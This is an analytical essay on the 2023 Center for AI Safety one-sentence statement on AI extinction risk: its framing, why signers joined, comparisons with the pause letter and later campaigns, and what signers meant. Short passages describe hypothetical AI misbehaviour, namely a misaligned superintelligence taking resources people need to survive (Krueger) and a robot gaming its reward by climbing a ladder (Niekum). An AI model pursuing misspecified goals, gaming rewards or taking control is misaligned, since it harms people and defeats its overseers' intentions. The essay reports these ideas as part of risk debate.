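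Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, applied this theory to twenty-five American texts on AI, including the statement. They sorted the texts by two kinds of language. In threat-based language, a speaker describes a direct danger to survival, often from a clear enemy, and calls for urgent, exceptional action. In risk-based language, a speaker describes conditions that could lead to harm and calls for precautions, such as safety margins and monitoring. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classed the statement as threat-based macrosecuritization because it presents AI as a danger to all humanity, calls for urgent action and puts AI next to nuclear war, which governments have treated as exceptional.

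They are right about humanity and about nuclear war. The rest of the classification is doubtful. CAIS named no enemy, whereas the report of the US National Security Commission on AI, one of their main examples of threat-based language, refers to China 696 times. CAIS called a range of AI risks "urgent" in the preamble, but the sentence that people signed does not use that word or propose any measure, exceptional or otherwise. "Mitigating the risk" is the language of insurance and public health, and by their own criteria the statement belongs with the risk-based texts.

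Their contrast with the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from several countries, shows how hard the line is to draw. They class the statements from those meetings as risk-based, although one warns of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", a time frame the CAIS statement doesn't give. The scientists at the meetings, unlike CAIS, also recommended research and international governance, so readers could see that they wanted fairly ordinary remedies. The CAIS statement names no remedy, and readers who start from the comparison with nuclear war may imagine a drastic one.

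No one seems to have published a similar study of the statement using the four frame alignment processes. The nearest work, *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025), instead studies "sociotechnical imaginaries", visions of the future that a group shares and tries to bring about. It compares a text on extinction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, with the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster technology and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on present harms. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three kinds of story make AI's path look inevitable and so narrow the choices that governments consider. They didn't analyze the CAIS statement, and their criticism applies less easily to it, since asking people to mitigate a risk assumes that they can.

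Securitization theory explains the word "extinction" better than framing theory does. An organizer who wanted only to connect compatible concerns could have written "serious harm", which more people would have accepted. Extinction is the strongest possible claim about survival, and it makes humanity the thing to protect. The theory also helps explain the comparisons, because readers already knew pandemics and nuclear war as dangers for which states set aside their usual rules. Governments had closed borders and schools for COVID-19 three years earlier, and they had built secret programs and inspection regimes around nuclear weapons.

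Framing theory better explains why CAIS stopped there. A speaker who wants emergency powers normally says what they are for, but CAIS asked for nothing specific. Its preamble is about making conversation easier among experts and the public, an odd aim for someone trying to take an issue out of ordinary debate. The mild phrase "a global priority alongside" also makes more sense as an attempt to keep many different people willing to sign.

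The two theories also draw attention to different consequences. Someone who sees the statement as bridging will ask whether people who cared about pandemics and nuclear war came to care about AI. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells worry about what governments do once they accept a nuclear comparison. They cite Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan, who predicted in 2017 that governments would consider extraordinary measures for AI like those of the early nuclear decades. A warning on behalf of humanity can turn into one about a rival country, and the comparison then supports a race to develop AI. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended speeding up the development of artificial general intelligence through a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

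## Did the brevity or the comparison win the signatures?

The organizers credited brevity. Krueger expected a single sentence to reach a broader consensus than a longer letter could. Hendrycks told Roose that CAIS "didn't want to push for a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", which "dilutes the message". He also told Fortune that a longer statement can lose its core message and that "people might object to small details" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*).

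Adding proposals to a statement can dilute its warning, because readers may remember the twentieth proposal and forget the danger. It can also give the people asked to sign more to object to. Only the second problem affects who signs, so only avoiding objections can explain why so many different people signed the 2023 statement.

Neither Krueger nor Hendrycks seems to have said publicly that the comparison would help collect signatures. Yet it takes up ten of the statement's 22 words, and an organizer who wanted the shortest possible text would have stopped at "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," which is already a complete sentence. In the press release, Hendrycks used the comparison to argue for new institutions, which suggests that he valued it mainly for its effect on readers.

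### What each extra claim costs

A long letter can lose most of its possible signers even if each of its claims is popular. Suppose an organizer drafts a letter with ten claims, and 90 percent of the experts on her mailing list accept each one. If the claims are independent, meaning that accepting one doesn't make an expert more or less likely to accept another, about 35 percent (0.9 to the tenth power) accept all ten. If she cuts the letter to three claims, the share rises to about 73 percent.

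The assumption of independence matters a lot. If the same tenth of the experts reject every claim, 90 percent accept the whole letter, however long it is. If a different tenth reject each claim, 70 percent accept a letter with three claims and nobody accepts one with ten. Real objections probably overlap in part. Someone who doubts that AI will ever be very capable will reject several claims, while a copyright lawyer may object only to the line about copyright.

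One contested demand can reduce support for a letter more than several mild claims do. Suppose nine of the ten claims each have the support of 90 percent, and the tenth, a call to halt research, has the support of 30 percent. About 12 percent then accept the whole letter. That figure rises to 24 percent if the organizer deletes seven of the mild claims, and to 39 percent if she deletes only the call to halt research.

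In its pause letter of about 600 words, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month halt, asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, and proposed regulations ranging from watermarks to legal liability. Two months later, CAIS published a much shorter statement with no contested demands. Because both the length and the content changed, it is hard to tell which change brought in the new signatories.

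By the same reasoning, the comparison should have lost CAIS signatures, because it gave people one more thing to reject. Brena, the retired researcher who found the mention of pandemics manipulative, is a known example. But the comparison may also have made the rest of the sentence easier to accept. "A global priority" alone does not indicate how high a priority, and Lazar and colleagues took it to mean one of the most urgent problems there are. Someone who thinks governments do rather little about pandemics can put AI alongside them without asking for much. Schneier, the clearest known case of someone who signed because of the comparison, reasoned this way. He would put the three dangers "in the same bucket", and he thought matching the effort spent on future pandemics was "a really low bar".

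### People who signed a letter they disagreed with

The arithmetic so far depends on people refusing to sign anything that contains a claim they reject. Many signers of the pause letter did not behave this way. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signers for their reasons for *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at MIT. They emailed the first hundred signers with public addresses and nearly every early signer connected with MIT, 143 people in all. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 of the signers.

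Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong. One anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa, said he had weighed up the text and found that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

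Most of them wanted attention for the subject but disagreed about whose attention mattered. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious". Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, thought a thousand signatures would achieve nothing by themselves but would achieve a good deal if regulators noticed them. Joe Kwon, whose research aims to make models behave as expected in new situations, would have been happy with the publicity even if the moratorium failed.

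Their fears varied just as much and included propaganda, phishing, lost jobs, badly paid data workers and the power of a few large companies. Most did not expect the catastrophe that parts of the letter warned about, and Vardi told an interviewer that "Doomsday is not upon us". At the other extreme, James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build a more powerful AI.

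The pause letter's length may therefore have won it signatures. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people sign a letter if it mentions at least one thing they care about strongly, and that 20 percent of them care strongly about each concern, independently of the others. Then 49 percent would sign a letter with three concerns, and 89 percent would sign one with ten. Someone worried about jobs could sign the pause letter because of its question about automating work and ignore the rest. The only AI risk in the CAIS statement was extinction, so a person who thought that was fantasy had much less reason to sign it.

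The survey can't show how common this behavior was. About a quarter of the people contacted took part, and all of them had signed. Struckman and Kupiec therefore heard nothing from the experts the first calculation is about, those who read the letter but didn't sign because they found one line unacceptable.

The totals don't settle the question either, because the Future of Life Institute invited the general public to sign the pause letter, whereas CAIS published only names that met its standard of prominence. The pause letter drew over 30,000 signatories, according to *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), and Struckman and Kupiec put the number at more than 50,000 within two months. Even the smaller figure is more than forty times the number of names on the CAIS list.

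Some signers of the pause letter made the nuclear comparison independently of CAIS. Struckman and Kupiec interviewed them in April and May, before the statement came out. Vardi, Phillip Isola of MIT and one anonymous respondent suggested, with varying confidence, that governments might regulate advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons. Vardi was more worried about present dangers than about doomsday, so the comparison could appeal to people who did not expect extinction.

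### Who objected to the pause

A professor who signs a call for a pause gives up little if the pause happens, but the head of an AI company would have to stop work. Company heads therefore have good reason to read every line, and the first calculation probably describes them better than it describes academics.

Altman had criticized the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", yet he signed the CAIS statement two months later. Meyer pointed out that the statement, at 22 words, hardly contains more nuance. Unlike the letter, though, it doesn't call for a pause. Meyer also suspected that its lack of detail appealed to Altman and Anthropic's leaders because it left their companies free to act as they liked.

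Hassabis had refused to sign the pause letter because, he said later, a halt would need the whole world to join, including China, and nobody could have monitored it. Yudkowsky had refused because he thought the institute was asking for far too little. He wanted governments to shut down frontier AI development altogether. Both men then signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement.

Altman, Hassabis and Yudkowsky disagree widely about AI policy, but each had objected to the demand in the Future of Life Institute's letter. None of them is known to have complained that the letter was too long or that it failed to mention nuclear war. Hassabis would have liked the CAIS statement to be longer, with a sentence about the benefits of AI. These three cases are good evidence that dropping the demand won signatures, but they give little support to the idea that brevity or the comparison did.

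### Agreement without shared reasons

CAIS was trying to achieve what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in a 1995 article, called an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people accept a conclusion although they differ about the reasons for it. One of his examples is the protection of endangered species. Some people think humans have duties to nature, some want stable ecosystems, and some hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. They can all vote for the same law without first settling which of them is right.

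Sunstein also described agreements in which people share an abstract principle but disagree about particular cases. Citizens who all believe in free speech may still argue about whether it protects pornography. Constitutions depend on agreements like this because their drafters could not settle every future case.

CAIS left out how AI might cause extinction and what to do about it. Roose reported that the statement was kept short to unite experts who might disagree about the risks or how to prevent them, and the Columbia Journalism Review gave the same explanation for its 22-word length. For example, one signer might fear that a terrorist will design a virus with an AI's help, and want to stop companies from releasing their models for anyone to download. Another might fear that nobody will be able to control a very capable AI, and want a ban. A third might run an AI company and want a system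 of licenses. Each would oppose at least one of the others' remedies, but all three could sign the statement.

The comparison suits incompletely theorized agreements, which Sunstein connected with the reasoning by analogy common in law. A judge can decide that a new case resembles an old one without a general theory of what makes cases alike. Similarly, a signer can accept that AI belongs with pandemics and nuclear war without specifying whether the resemblance lies in the number of deaths, the need for international cooperation or governments' neglect of all three. The comparison adds a claim, but because the claim is loose, it probably put off fewer people than a precise one of the same length would have.

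Sunstein thought such agreements were often a good thing. People who will never share a philosophy still have to live under the same laws, and they can show each other respect by not needlessly attacking one another's deepest beliefs. But these agreements give little help once somebody has to choose a remedy. A list that includes both Altman and Yudkowsky is impressive because they disagree so much, but their disagreement also means that a government can't use the list to decide what to do.

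### How private worry stays private

Hendrycks's other explanation was that the statement served as a "coming-out" for people who had worried in private, which had nothing to do with its wording. If he was right, many signers were already convinced and were waiting for others to join them.

Researchers had some reason to wait before speaking up. *Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023), published in New Scientist in April, described a White House briefing at which a reporter asked whether it was crazy to worry that "literally everyone on Earth will die" because of AI. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, couldn't suppress her laughter. Krueger asked in the article why more experts weren't speaking up. He later told the Canadian committee that it was partly because researchers feared for their careers.

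The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how people who agree can all stay silent. In his threshold model, each person joins a public action once enough others have joined, and the number needed, called the threshold, varies from person to person. His best-known example was a riot, but the model also applies to opinions.

Suppose ten researchers all fear extinction from AI. One will speak whatever the others do, so her threshold is zero. Two more will speak once two others have. The remaining seven have thresholds of three, four, five and so on up to nine. The first researcher speaks, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people, so nobody joins her. An outsider sees one researcher who seems eccentric and nine who don't seem worried.

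A small change would lead all ten researchers to speak. If one of the two with a threshold of two had a threshold of one instead, she would join the first speaker. Those two speakers would be enough for the other researcher with a threshold of two, three would be enough for the person with a threshold of three, and so on through the group. An observer would see almost everyone silent in the original group and everyone raising the alarm in this one, even though the two groups hold the same beliefs and differ only in one member's courage.

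An organizer can get the second result without changing how willing anyone is to sign. She asks each researcher privately, promises to publish nothing until she has all ten names, and then releases them together. Each signer then has nine co-signers, which is as many as anyone in the group needs. The public list also creates the common knowledge that CAIS wanted.

CAIS did roughly this, gathering more than 350 names before it published any and starting with Hinton and a few other prominent researchers. The order matters if people give more weight to some names than to others. In the original group of ten, if everyone counts the first speaker as two people because she is famous, both researchers with a threshold of two will join her and the rest will follow. Tegmark's email to Brena named three famous signers in its subject line, so Brena knew in advance that he would be in distinguished company.

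Granovetter's model includes neither brevity nor the comparison. A list of names under a 600-word letter can also show people that they aren't alone. But brevity makes it clearer what a signer has admitted to. Someone who saw Vardi's name on the pause letter couldn't have known that he rejected most of it. A single sentence leaves less room for private reservations, and the Center for AI Safety's preamble called the statement "succinct" while promising to open up discussion. The comparison may have blurred the message a little, since Schneier wrote afterward that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" and not to the comparisons.

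### Four public statements

Later campaigns provide some more evidence. In September 2025 the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations General Assembly. Its signers urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what nobody may do with AI, or allow an AI to do, and on how to enforce those limits.

A month later the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, about AI that would far surpass people at almost everything. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the text. The signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The preamble closely resembles CAIS's, also describing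 the statement as "succinct" and aiming to create "common knowledge", this time of how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence.

| Statement | Text and demand | Comparison | Notable signers | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | About 600 words; halt training of the largest models for six months | Technologies that society had halted before, such as human cloning | Bengio, Musk, Steve Wozniak | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Yudkowsky |
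| CAIS statement, May 2023 | 22 words; treat extinction risk as a global priority, by no stated means | Pandemics and nuclear war | Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Yudkowsky | Musk, Wozniak, Yann LeCun |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Under 200 words; reach an enforceable international agreement by the end of 2026 | None, though engineered pandemics appear as a danger that AI could worsen | Hinton, Bengio, Ressa | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei |
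| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | 30 words; prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold | None | Hinton, Bengio, Wozniak, Steve Bannon | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei |

The Statement on Superintelligence is the most useful case to compare with the 2023 statement. It is only eight words longer, and Hinton and Bengio signed both, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed only the earlier one. So a short text is not enough to get company heads to sign. Their absence may be due to the later statement's demand for a prohibition on superintelligence, or to its lack of a comparison with familiar dangers. The demand is a much better explanation, since the prohibition would have outlawed a technology that their companies were trying to build.

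The same statement shows that organizers can attract a wide range of people without mentioning pandemics or nuclear war. More than 2,000 people had signed when The Daily Beast published *'Godfathers of AI' Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*, which lists royals, politicians, business leaders and television personalities among them. Both Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, and Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, signed it.

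The Red Lines call falls between the two. It addressed its demand to governments, and some prominent employees of the companies signed it, including Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, but the chief executives did not. This fits the idea that a demand is harder to sign the more directly it affects the signer's own business.

The Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2017, count against brevity as the main explanation. They are a list of 23 statements about how to develop AI, each supported by at least 90 percent of the people at a conference. If each had exactly 90 percent support and objections were independent, about 9 percent of those people would have accepted the whole list. Yet Hassabis, Bengio and LeCun all endorsed it. One of its principles was that catastrophic and existential risks from AI require planning and mitigation in proportion to their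 expected impact. CAIS asked for something similar in 2023, in a much shorter text that added the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and LeCun would not sign it.

The Asilomar signers may have done what the pause letter's signers did, and supported the list as a whole without agreeing with every item. The danger also seemed more remote in 2017, so endorsing the principle was easier. But the list didn't require anyone to stop doing anything, and in this respect it is closer to the 2023 statement than to the pause letter.

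Demands can also do harm that doesn't show up in a count of signatures. Mowshowitz, who was happy to sign the CAIS statement and called it "a very good sentence", argues that the pause letter weakened the statement's impact. He writes that for years people have used the letter to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, assuming that the person must have wanted a pause in 2023. If he is right, leaving demands out of the statement didn't protect it from one that someone else had made two months earlier.

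### Why these cases can't separate the explanations

A statement can be short or long, with or without a demand, and with or without a comparison to other dangers, and the four cases in the table cover only a few of these eight combinations. The 2023 statement is the only one of the four that asks for no particular measure and the only one that uses pandemics and nuclear war as a comparison, so any difference between it and the others could come from either feature. The twelve-word version without the comparison would help most to separate the two, but CAIS never published it.

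Circumstances also changed between the pause letter and the statement. Hinton still worked at Google when the letter came out but had left by the time of the statement, so he may have signed only the statement for reasons unrelated to its wording. The letter may also have made people more willing to sign the statement in May, because it had made the subject more respectable. Struckman and Kupiec thought it had helped to make the risks of AI "almost as mainstream as AI itself". The organizers were different too, and some researchers may have avoided a letter associated with Musk but been comfortable with a statement whose list of signatories began with Hinton.

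In Granovetter's model, a slight change in one person's threshold can turn a list of one name into a list of ten, even when everyone's opinions stay the same. Two statements could therefore attract very different numbers of signers because of who answered the first few emails, and an observer who compared only the texts and the totals would wrongly attribute the difference to the wording.

A better test would be an experiment in which an organizer randomly sends half of her contacts the 12-word version and half the 22-word version, then counts how many in each group agree to sign. To detect a rise from 30 to 40 percent reliably, she would need about 350 people in each group, for a total close to the number on the CAIS list today. She would also have to stop them from comparing emails, which is difficult in a field where many of the leading figures know each other. The result would be an average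 over hundreds of researchers and would not explain much about why Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed, because she couldn't ask those three the same question twice and expect independent answers.

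## Who signed, who did not, and what did they think it meant?

Professors made up most of the first list. A copy of the Center for AI Safety's page from 31 May 2023, the day after the release, lists about 375 names, including roughly a hundred professors who work on AI. By October 2024 the center listed about 690 people, labelling some 310 of them "AI Scientists" and nearly all the others "Other Notable Figures".

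The labels are loose. A director of marketing science at Meta is listed as an AI scientist, while Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, is listed only as a notable figure. The job titles beside the names are more informative, so the table counts signers by job title. The counts are approximate because some people hold more than one job.

| Job title mentions | 31 May 2023 | October 2024 |
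|---|---|---|
| Google or Google DeepMind | 38 | 85 |
| OpenAI (staff) | 15 | 29 |
| Anthropic | 10 | 15 |
| Meta | 0 | 2 |
| Philosophy | 21 | 25 |
| Nuclear weapons, nuclear energy or disarmament | 3 | 7 |
| Infectious disease or pandemics | 4 | 4 |
| Climate | 2 | 2 |
| All names on the list | 375 | 690 |

Employees of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made up about a sixth of the signatories on the first list and a little under a fifth on the later one. They made up a much larger share of the names at the top, where CAIS put Hassabis, Altman and Amodei directly after Hinton and Bengio.

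The first list also included former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid, Taiwan's digital minister Audrey Tang and the musician Grimes. Bill Gates, US congressman Ted Lieu and a former prime minister of Nepal were added later, as was Apollo 9 astronaut Russell Schweickart, who co-founded an organization that works on asteroid impacts, a danger CAIS left out of its comparison.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) seldom updates the signatories' job titles. In January 2026 it still listed Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist and Mira Murati as OpenAI's chief technology officer, although both had left in 2024 and founded their own companies. The page is a good record of who signed and where they worked around that time, but it doesn't reliably show what they think now.

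### Signers from nuclear and pandemic work

In its press release, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) included "pandemic scientists" and "nuclear scientists" in what it called a historic coalition. Going by job titles, the first list had only seven of them, but they matter out of proportion to their number because they know the dangers that CAIS was comparing with AI.

Three worked on nuclear matters. Angela Kane had been the United Nations' High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, Ju Li is a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, and Carl Robichaud made grants on nuclear weapons at Longview Philanthropy. The other four were Stephen Luby, who studies infectious diseases at Stanford; the epidemiologists Leonid Chindelevitch and Nathaniel Osgood; and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who managed grants for pandemic preparedness at Open Philanthropy.

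Robichaud and Snyder-Beattie both worked for funders close to the effective altruism movement, where people already grouped these risks together. Snyder-Beattie's employer, Open Philanthropy, also provided most of CAIS's funding, more than 90 percent according to VentureBeat's *Doomer advisor joins Musk’s xAI*. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, and its co-chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, also signed. Their support seems to have been sincere, but it doesn't show that CAIS had persuaded specialists outside its own circle.

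By October 2024, four more people with nuclear experience had signed the statement, including Allison Macfarlane, a former head of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Andy Weber, who had overseen nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs at the Pentagon. Nobody whose title mentions infectious disease had joined them.

Some signers have worked on nuclear war or pandemics, though their job titles don't show it. Martin Hellman, who signed as an emeritus professor of electrical engineering, helped invent public-key cryptography and has spent decades trying to estimate the chance that nuclear deterrence will fail. Alan Robock, one of the two signers whose titles mention climate, is an authority on nuclear winter. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, has warned for years that someone could engineer a pandemic. A generous count of such people might bring the total to 20, still less than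 3 percent of the list.

Neither Hellman nor Kane seems to have explained publicly why they signed. Kane's career is compatible with the equal-importance reading, since a disarmament official might well think AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons. She might equally have hoped only that governments would negotiate over AI as they have over warheads. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben also signed, and an explanation from him is hard to find, but his signature is less puzzling because his 2019 book *Falter* treated AI, genetic engineering and climate change as threats to the human future.

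One signatory, the former British defence secretary and nuclear disarmament campaigner Des Browne, was on the list of 31 May 2023 but not on the copy from October 2024. He may have asked CAIS to remove his name, or someone may have deleted it by accident while editing the page.

### Refusals and absences

A missing name is weak evidence of disagreement, especially in the first days after the statement's release. In the discussion under *Statement on AI Extinction*, one participant complained that CAIS had published no new signatures since at least the day before the announcement, so anyone the participant persuaded to sign would not find their own name on the list. The participant also thought the delay defeated part of the purpose, because a worried academic is unlikely to work with Hinton or Hassabis and would gain more from learning which colleagues in their department had signed.

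Meta is the clearest case of people declining to sign. CAIS pointed out in its press release that the company's leaders had not signed, and RTÉ's *Top AI CEOs, experts raise 'risk of extinction' from AI* noted that CAIS had singled Meta out. Hendrycks said that CAIS had asked many Meta employees to sign, according to Dunya News' *What artificial intelligence can do to humans*, and Meta did not immediately comment. Some supporters wondered whether a company policy had stopped people from signing. Any such policy did not stop everyone, because a research scientist at Meta AI and the director of marketing science had both signed by October 2024.

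Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research and shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. For years he had publicly dismissed the idea that AI would wipe out humanity. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team, also rejected the claim about extinction. About a week after the release, he published a letter to his readers titled *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, in which he said he respected some of the scientists who had signed. His public disagreement doesn't show that he turned down an invitation to sign, since he may never have received one.

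Elon Musk's absence is harder to explain. The Next Web's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction,’ warn European tech luminaries* (2023) called him a notable absentee because he had long raised concerns about AI. Supporters in *Statement on AI Extinction* guessed that CAIS hadn't asked him because he was controversial, or that it hadn't managed to reach him. The first guess seems to be wrong, since Hendrycks said on the day of release that CAIS had invited him.

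Musk probably didn't object to the statement's content. He had signed the pause letter, which asked for much more, and had compared AI with nuclear weapons as early as 2014. He was also on good terms with the organizer, Hendrycks, who went on to advise Musk's company xAI. According to Time, Hendrycks had predicted in 2021 that Musk would return in 2023 to the effort to build safe AI. Two of xAI's co-founders, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, had signed by October 2024, but Musk had not.

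Other gaps drew less attention. Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer signed, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, did not sign either, although dozens of his employees did. Nadella and Pichai may have disagreed with the statement, been cautious for legal reasons or been too busy to respond. The CAIS press release listed "an author" of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning among the signatories, meaning Andrew Barto. The other author, Richard Sutton, isn't on the list, and has since said that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and not fear it.

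### Bruce Schneier's second thoughts

Schneier is a well-known writer on computer security who teaches at Harvard. On 1 June 2023, two days after the statement came out, he wrote that the press coverage had surprised him. He quoted New York Times and BBC headlines that contained the word "extinction" and said he didn't believe AI threatened that. He thought the statement put AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war, which he considered serious but "not something to panic over".

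A month before his mistake, he had given a talk at the RSA Conference, a large security industry meeting, about how human power was outgrowing the systems that govern it. He had named AI, the internet, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and nuclear weapons as technologies where hacking and bad incentives could be catastrophic for society. CAIS's list looked like a shorter version of his own, so he accepted it. He paid little attention to the word "extinction", although it is the fifth word of the statement.

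Schneier does worry about catastrophes involving AI, but of a different sort. In his 2018 book *Click Here to Kill Everybody*, he described the fear of AI as "a mirror of our own society" and expected new security problems to appear well before very powerful machines. He was concerned that AI and robots act directly on the physical world and are vulnerable to what he calls class breaks, in which an attacker who finds a flaw in one system can use it against every system of the same type. For example, someone who works out how to disable one self-driving car might be able to disable every car that runs the same software. Such an attack could kill a great many people without coming close to causing human extinction.

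In the week he signed the statement, he also publicly agreed with Lazar and colleagues, who were among its best-known critics, that the more urgent harms of AI should carry more weight. He concluded that he should "learn not to sign on to group statements", though his name was still on the list in October 2024.

Schneier's case shows that the comparison could change what a signer thought "extinction" meant. Most people think of pandemics and nuclear war as disasters that humanity would survive. With those in mind, a reader may take "extinction" as a strong way of saying "very bad". Someone who takes the word literally may instead read the comparison as a claim about the danger's importance.

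Nobody seems to have surveyed the statement's signers as Struckman and Kupiec surveyed those of the pause letter, so it is hard to know how many others read the sentence as he did. But the two lists overlap. Moshe Vardi, who told Struckman and Kupiec that doomsday was not upon us, had signed the CAIS statement by October 2024. He may have changed his mind, or he may have thought that a distant risk of extinction still deserves attention. He may also have cared more about the general warning than the exact words, as he did with the pause letter. If so, keeping the statement to 22 words did less than one might expect to stop people from signing without fully agreeing with its wording.

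### What other signers meant

The organizers meant extinction literally. Hendrycks told Australia's ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" and that AI poses serious risks of human extinction (*Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*).

Krueger described to the Canadian committee how AI might cause human extinction. In his account, developers know only approximately how to give an AI the goals and values they intend. A small error may not matter in a weak system, but a superintelligent one might pursue its slightly wrong goals by taking over the resources that people need to stay alive, even if it didn't hate anyone.

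Hinton was also talking about the survival of humanity. On the day the statement came out, RTÉ noted that he had recently told Reuters AI might be a "more urgent" threat to humanity than climate change. He was still defending the extinction claim in September 2026, when he told the BBC that a 10 percent risk of human extinction seemed "a not unreasonable estimate", as reported in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

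Bengio's proposals are the best evidence of how seriously he took the danger. He wanted more technical and political research on safety and a complete ban on lethal autonomous weapons. According to DW, he also recommended forbidding AI systems, for now, from pursuing goals in the real world.

Scott Niekum, who runs a robotics and AI safety laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, gave the statement a broader meaning. NPR interviewed him that week, and Michigan Public's *Experts issue a dire warning about AI and encourage limits be imposed* has the highlights. When asked whether unregulated AI would mean the end of civilization, he gave the example of an engineer who wants to teach a robot to jump and rewards it for every inch it gets off the ground. The robot might fetch a ladder and climb it, which earns the reward without any jumping and may scratch something on the way. Niekum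 worried that a self-driving car or a weapon could follow its instructions just as literally.

He then spoke about facial recognition, which works less well on Black people and has led to false arrests. He placed such harms on the same spectrum as catastrophic ones, and said that one reason for the statement was that researchers had neglected safety and the reduction of harm, "both short-term and long-term". The sentence he signed covers only the catastrophic end of that spectrum. Unlike Schneier, who disowned the word "extinction", he treated extinction as the worst outcome of a problem that had already begun.

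Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas who was then working on safety at OpenAI, apparently thought extinction unlikely. A participant in the *Statement on AI Extinction* discussion reported that Aaronson had just put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 percent. Another participant, who also worked at OpenAI, put it at 70 percent. People with either estimate could agree with the statement, but the two estimates lead to very different views about slowing down AI development.

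The participant at 70 percent made a rough calculation that counted only people alive today. The participant guessed that about 2 percent of people die each year, so a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the danger by 2 percentage points. This assumes that safe advanced AI would prevent those deaths. A danger of 70 percent could be lowered by that much many times, and the participant thought that even 10 percent would probably justify waiting a few years. On the same reasoning, someone at 2 percent could justify one year at most, and only if that year removed the danger completely. The true death rate is under 1 percent, so fewer people would die during a delay than the participant guessed, and anyone who cares about future generations would accept a longer wait. Even so, an estimate of 70 percent would justify a much longer delay than an estimate of 2 percent.

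The participant who had reported Aaronson's figure replied that people who put the danger at 10 percent might want a short delay but hesitate to join a campaign for one, because they couldn't control how long the delay would last. They could sign CAIS's statement without that worry, since it asked for no delay.

### The coalition since 2023

Krueger (2026) called for an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems, which is the work that the company heads on his list are doing. He wrote that extinction could be more likely than not. He told the Canadian committee that one way to enforce a halt would be to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, which he thought possible because so few companies are involved. He has founded a nonprofit, Evitable, to campaign against the race to superintelligence.

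Altman, Hassabis and Amodei have kept building AI since signing. The Center for AI Safety listed Amodei fifth among the signatories in 2023. Early in 2026, its *AI Safety Newsletter #69* reported that Amodei's company, Anthropic, had removed a core safety commitment. In November the newsletter ran the headline "Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public".

Not every signer has moved toward one of these camps. Paul Christiano, who signed in 2023 as director of the Alignment Research Center, had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely. In September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" that people would soon permanently lose control of AI, and said that most people could die. He then joined OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce the danger, Semafor reported. Krueger, who had a similar fear, had tried to stop the AI race from outside.

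Signers who disagree still talk to one another. Aaronson (2026) announced in February that he was hosting a talk at his university by Nate Soares, another signer. Soares had written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, and the title implies a risk far above 2 percent.

The signers' disagreement over whether to pause AI development was public before the statement came out. PBS reported that leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had rejected the pause letter's call for a halt. Bengio had signed the letter. On the day the statement was released, Roose wrote that many of the people warning about AI were "furiously racing" to build it faster than their competitors.

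Readers who saw only the list of signatories would have missed this division, especially if they were new to the subject. Bengio is second on the list and Altman fourth, with nothing to indicate that Bengio had just asked for a halt to Altman's work.

The two sides have moved further apart since then. Krueger spent six months helping to set up Britain's AI Safety Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI and advised officials. He left in early 2024 and has since called many of the methods "silly", according to Mattila. Anthropic dropped a commitment in 2026 that it had still held at the time. It isn't clear whether Krueger would have asked for a ban in May 2023, or how many other signers would have supported him, because CAIS published only their names and jobs.

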